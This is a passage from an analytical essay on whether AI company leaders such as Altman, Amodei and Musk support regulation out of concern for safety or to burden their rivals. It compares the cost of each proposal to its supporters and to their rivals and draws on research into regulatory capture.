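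The licensing scheme appeared to restrict OpenAI at least as much as any other company, because OpenAI had the most capable model and would probably have reached the threshold first. But Altman also said that the scheme was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not for the models of the time. GPT-4 would therefore have stayed on sale, and nobody would have needed a licence until some later model.

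The proposal also earned Altman immediate goodwill, while OpenAI would have needed a licence only if Congress had acted. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, telling reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs".

SB 1047 is a useful comparison because it would have burdened almost the same companies as a federal licence. OpenAI could prefer a federal licence to a state law without contradicting itself, but it could hardly have objected that the bill targeted the wrong companies.

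### Amodei's tests

Ten weeks after Altman testified, Amodei made three recommendations to the same subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023). The first was to secure the supply chain for AI, from the machines that make chips to the finished models on companies' servers. The second was a "testing and auditing regime", under which new models would have to pass safety tests during training and again before release. The third was to fund research on testing, which he thought was far less developed for AI than for aircraft.

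The second recommendation would have been a heavy burden on Anthropic, which was behind OpenAI at the time and needed better models to catch up. Amodei wrote that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He had not signed the pause letter four months earlier, but the recommendation would in effect have forced any developer that couldn't pass the tests to pause.

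Amodei also linked the recommendations, arguing that restricting China's access to chips would give the United States "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". One way to judge him is therefore whether he kept asking for limits on American companies, including his own, as well as on foreign rivals.

Amodei kept asking for limits on rivals, but his support for limits on his own company weakened for a while. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to drop most enforcement before harm occurs, and in 2025 Amodei proposed a federal law that mainly required disclosure. In June 2026 he called for compulsory tests again. He has since said that the science was too immature for such a law in 2023 and 2024, but in his testimony he had already asked for compulsory tests while describing the science of testing as "in its infancy".

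An innocent explanation for the change is that Anthropic had trouble applying the safety policy it adopted two months after the testimony. Political convenience is another possible explanation, since chip controls kept bipartisan support while compulsory testing lost most of its Republican support.

### Chips, open weights and Musk

Export controls on chips burden Anthropic very little. They mainly hurt Chinese developers, who get fewer chips, and chipmakers such as Nvidia, which lose sales. American developers may even gain if chips that can't go to China become easier to buy at home. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) describes Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as having been on opposite sides over China and open-source AI all year.

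Anthropic has steadily pressed for limits on China. In December 2025 its head of national security, Chhabra, testified to the Senate about countering China. *Statement for the Record* (Chhabra, 2025) introduced Anthropic as the world's fourth most valuable private company. The company has since said that the main task for democracies is deciding "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". In his November 2026 essay, Amodei still wanted to hold "the line on export controls" while negotiating with China on safety.

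Anthropic accepted one related cost when it stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. Giving up that revenue is better evidence that he believes what he says about China than asking Washington to restrict another company's sales.

Limits on open-weight models would also mainly restrict other companies. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei warned that criminals could repurpose such models if they became powerful enough, and he listed "uncontrolled release" as a way for AI to leak abroad. He didn't propose a ban, but strict tests before release would be harder on Meta, which can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, than on Anthropic. Altman was more supportive of open models in 2023, but only those below his proposed capability threshold.

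Musk backed both the 2023 pause letter and SB 1047 when his company was behind. His support for the letter is more suspect, because its ceiling would have let xAI catch up, while SB 1047 would have put the same duties on xAI as on the leaders once xAI trained a large enough model. His support for Amodei's first pacing essay in September 2026 committed him to nothing specific. Supporting a ceiling when xAI is the company closest to it would be a better test of his willingness to be bound.

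### Who would have paid

| Proposal | Cost to the supporter | Cost to rivals | Did support depend on binding rivals too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for the most capable models (Altman, 2023) | High, but only for later models | The same for Google; low for start-ups | Yes |
| Tests that models must pass (Amodei, 2023) | High | The same | Yes |
| Six-month pause above GPT-4 (Musk, 2023) | Almost none | High for OpenAI | Yes |
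| SB 1047 (Musk, and Anthropic with reservations, 2024) | Moderate | Similar for large developers; low for start-ups | The bill bound them all |
| Chip export controls (Amodei, since 2023) | Low | High for Chinese developers and chipmakers | No |
| Controls on some model weights (Anthropic, 2025) | Almost none | Possibly high for open-weight developers | No |
| Government power to block a release (Anthropic, June 2026) | High | The same for large developers | Yes |
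| Embedded evaluators (Amodei, September 2026) | Fairly low | None until a law requires them | No |
| 60- to 90-day wait (Amodei, November 2026) | Moderate | About the same | Yes, beyond the first 14 days |

None of the proposals would have placed a heavy burden on its supporter alone. The payoff table in the first section predicts this for leaders who fear both catastrophe and falling behind. So none of these leaders has yet had to bear the full burden of a rule they proposed.

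### The capture charge

Critics raised the danger of regulatory capture at Altman's hearing. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur who testified beside him, supported an agency but warned that officials might burden companies so heavily that "only the big players can do it". Blumenthal added that companies would outmaneuver a regulator that lacked enough money and scientific expertise.

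Marcus was describing rules so heavy that they keep small firms out. Blumenthal's worry was closer to the one in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which argues that lawmakers who know little about a new technology turn for advice to the dominant companies, which have their own interests. That often produces rules that are too light for everyone, so the two dangers call for different remedies.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, mostly makes the first charge. In August 2026 he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. In October he attacked the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations in Anthropic's draft bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him saying that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier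 companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

He made his fullest argument in response to Amodei's November essay. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote in a post quoted in *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He added that the approach would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

The arithmetic supports him if there are no exemptions. Suppose audits, evaluators and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of sales for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $200 million, so the rule could drive the smaller company out of business and barely affect the larger one.

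Sacks is also right that a compute threshold alone gives start-ups less protection every year. An H100, a chip that many developers used for training in 2024, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2 an hour per chip, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, which plenty of start-ups can afford. The first section's forecast that at least 103 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028 also supports his point.

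But lawmakers can fix this by adding a financial threshold, as Anthropic's June plan did. Under that plan, the $200 million company would have no duties unless it also spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A company with just over $500 million in AI revenue would pay about 4% of it, a noticeable burden but hardly a barrier for a business that size. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

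The charge is strongest for a company that has raised billions from investors but has almost no sales. Anthropic's spending test would cover such a company, which might well become a competitor. But the company could also build a model as dangerous as Anthropic's, so exempting it would leave a gap in the law. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

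Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replies that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to regulatory capture and that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Aviation, Amodei's favourite comparison, is one industry that does, but it is less reassuring about capture. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes then crashed, killing 346 people. The regulator's main failure was trusting a large company too much.

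Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants product liability, instead of an approval regime, to discipline AI companies, and thinks they can slow down without asking for anything in return. Liability avoids a fixed entry fee, but a small company that causes a catastrophe can't pay for the damage, so relying on liability alone favours small firms partly by leaving victims to bear more of the risk. Sacks's point about slowing down is partly fair, since Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can slow down a little.

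### What research on influence has found

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. By this definition, a company's lobbying isn't capture if it leads to a good law or if it fails.

In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with people who work on AI policy in government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They showed interviewees a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

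Most interviewees worried that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted the common view that companies use regulation to keep out rivals. One said that developers weren't yet seeking such an advantage because they hadn't commercialised their products successfully. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars, since the price already keeps small firms out.

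| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it as important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by framing regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what officials know about the technology | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

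One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it pays nothing extra while competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's support for SB 53 looks a lot like this, except that its competitors already had similar practices, so it would have gained little advantage.

The study is limited because its sample was small, no interviewee then worked for a developer of general-purpose models, and the interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047. Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also caution that some accusations of capture serve the accuser's own interests, citing the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as an example. Sacks is a technology investor too, which is a reason to check his arguments but doesn't make them wrong.

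Birhane and colleagues found a similar emphasis in news coverage. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and identified 249 instances in their 100 articles. The most common types were shaping public debate and evading or stretching existing laws, which are mostly ways of escaping rules.

The cases in the earlier sections support the interviewees' view more than Sacks's. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and lobbying helped to weaken SB 53 and the RAISE Act. These companies seem to have cared more about avoiding costs than about raising their competitors' costs. Even Anthropic's October draft, which Sacks thought too broad, would have let evaluators certify themselves. That would make compliance cheaper for everyone, which a company trying to price out start-ups would be unlikely to want.

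### One rule, two motives

A leader can sincerely want a rule that hurts rivals more than their own company, because the rivals may be the main source of danger. Suppose a leader believes their own company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year and a careless competitor has a 5% chance. A law requiring tests that the leader's company already runs would delay the competitor by six months while it learns to run them. The law would barely burden the leader's company and would remove a large part of the risk, but a leader who cared only about market share would support it just as eagerly.

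Support for such a rule is therefore weak evidence of whether a leader is sincere. If 90% of sincere leaders and 80% of the others would back chip export controls, a leader's support for them raises the chance that the leader is sincere from 50% to only 53%.

Lawmakers could get better evidence about motives by replacing the fixed cost of evaluations with a levy proportional to revenue, because the two motives would then lead to different choices. If evaluating the whole industry cost $200 million a year, a developer with half of the industry's revenue would pay $100 million, and a small one would pay very little. A leading developer that wants evaluations because they reduce risk should accept this, while one that wants to burden small competitors would no longer have that reason to support them. Anthropic's June plan already ties fines, though not evaluation costs, to worldwide revenue,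 which counts slightly against the capture theory.

It also helps to compare what a company asks for when it is behind with what it asks for when it is ahead. Anthropic trailed OpenAI in July 2023. Karpf described it as beating OpenAI by September 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares and had made a profit for two quarters in a row. Amodei asked for compulsory tests in 2023, when they might have stopped Anthropic from catching up, and again in 2026, when they could delay the models that kept it ahead. Commercial advantage alone doesn't easily explain both requests. His call for pacing is more ambiguous, because slowing everyone down could preserve Anthropic's lead but could also disappoint investors who are paying for rapid growth.

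OpenAI does less well on the same check. Altman called for licences when OpenAI was ahead and Congress was unlikely to create them, then called government approval "disastrous" in 2025. He proposed a shared ceiling on superintelligence in November 2026, after Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI commercially. A ceiling could help OpenAI as the 2023 pause could have helped Musk, although OpenAI's models are advanced enough that they might reach it first.

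Private documents are probably the best evidence, because many companies, as Wei and colleagues note, are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public. A company's internal papers would be strong evidence of a commercial motive if they discussed a rule mainly in terms of which competitors it would slow down, and strong evidence against one if they recommended the rule despite forecasting a net loss for the company. Outsiders have so far seen mostly lobbying papers and one leaked draft bill, which show what companies asked for but seldom why. Lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI may eventually make more of the internal discussion public.
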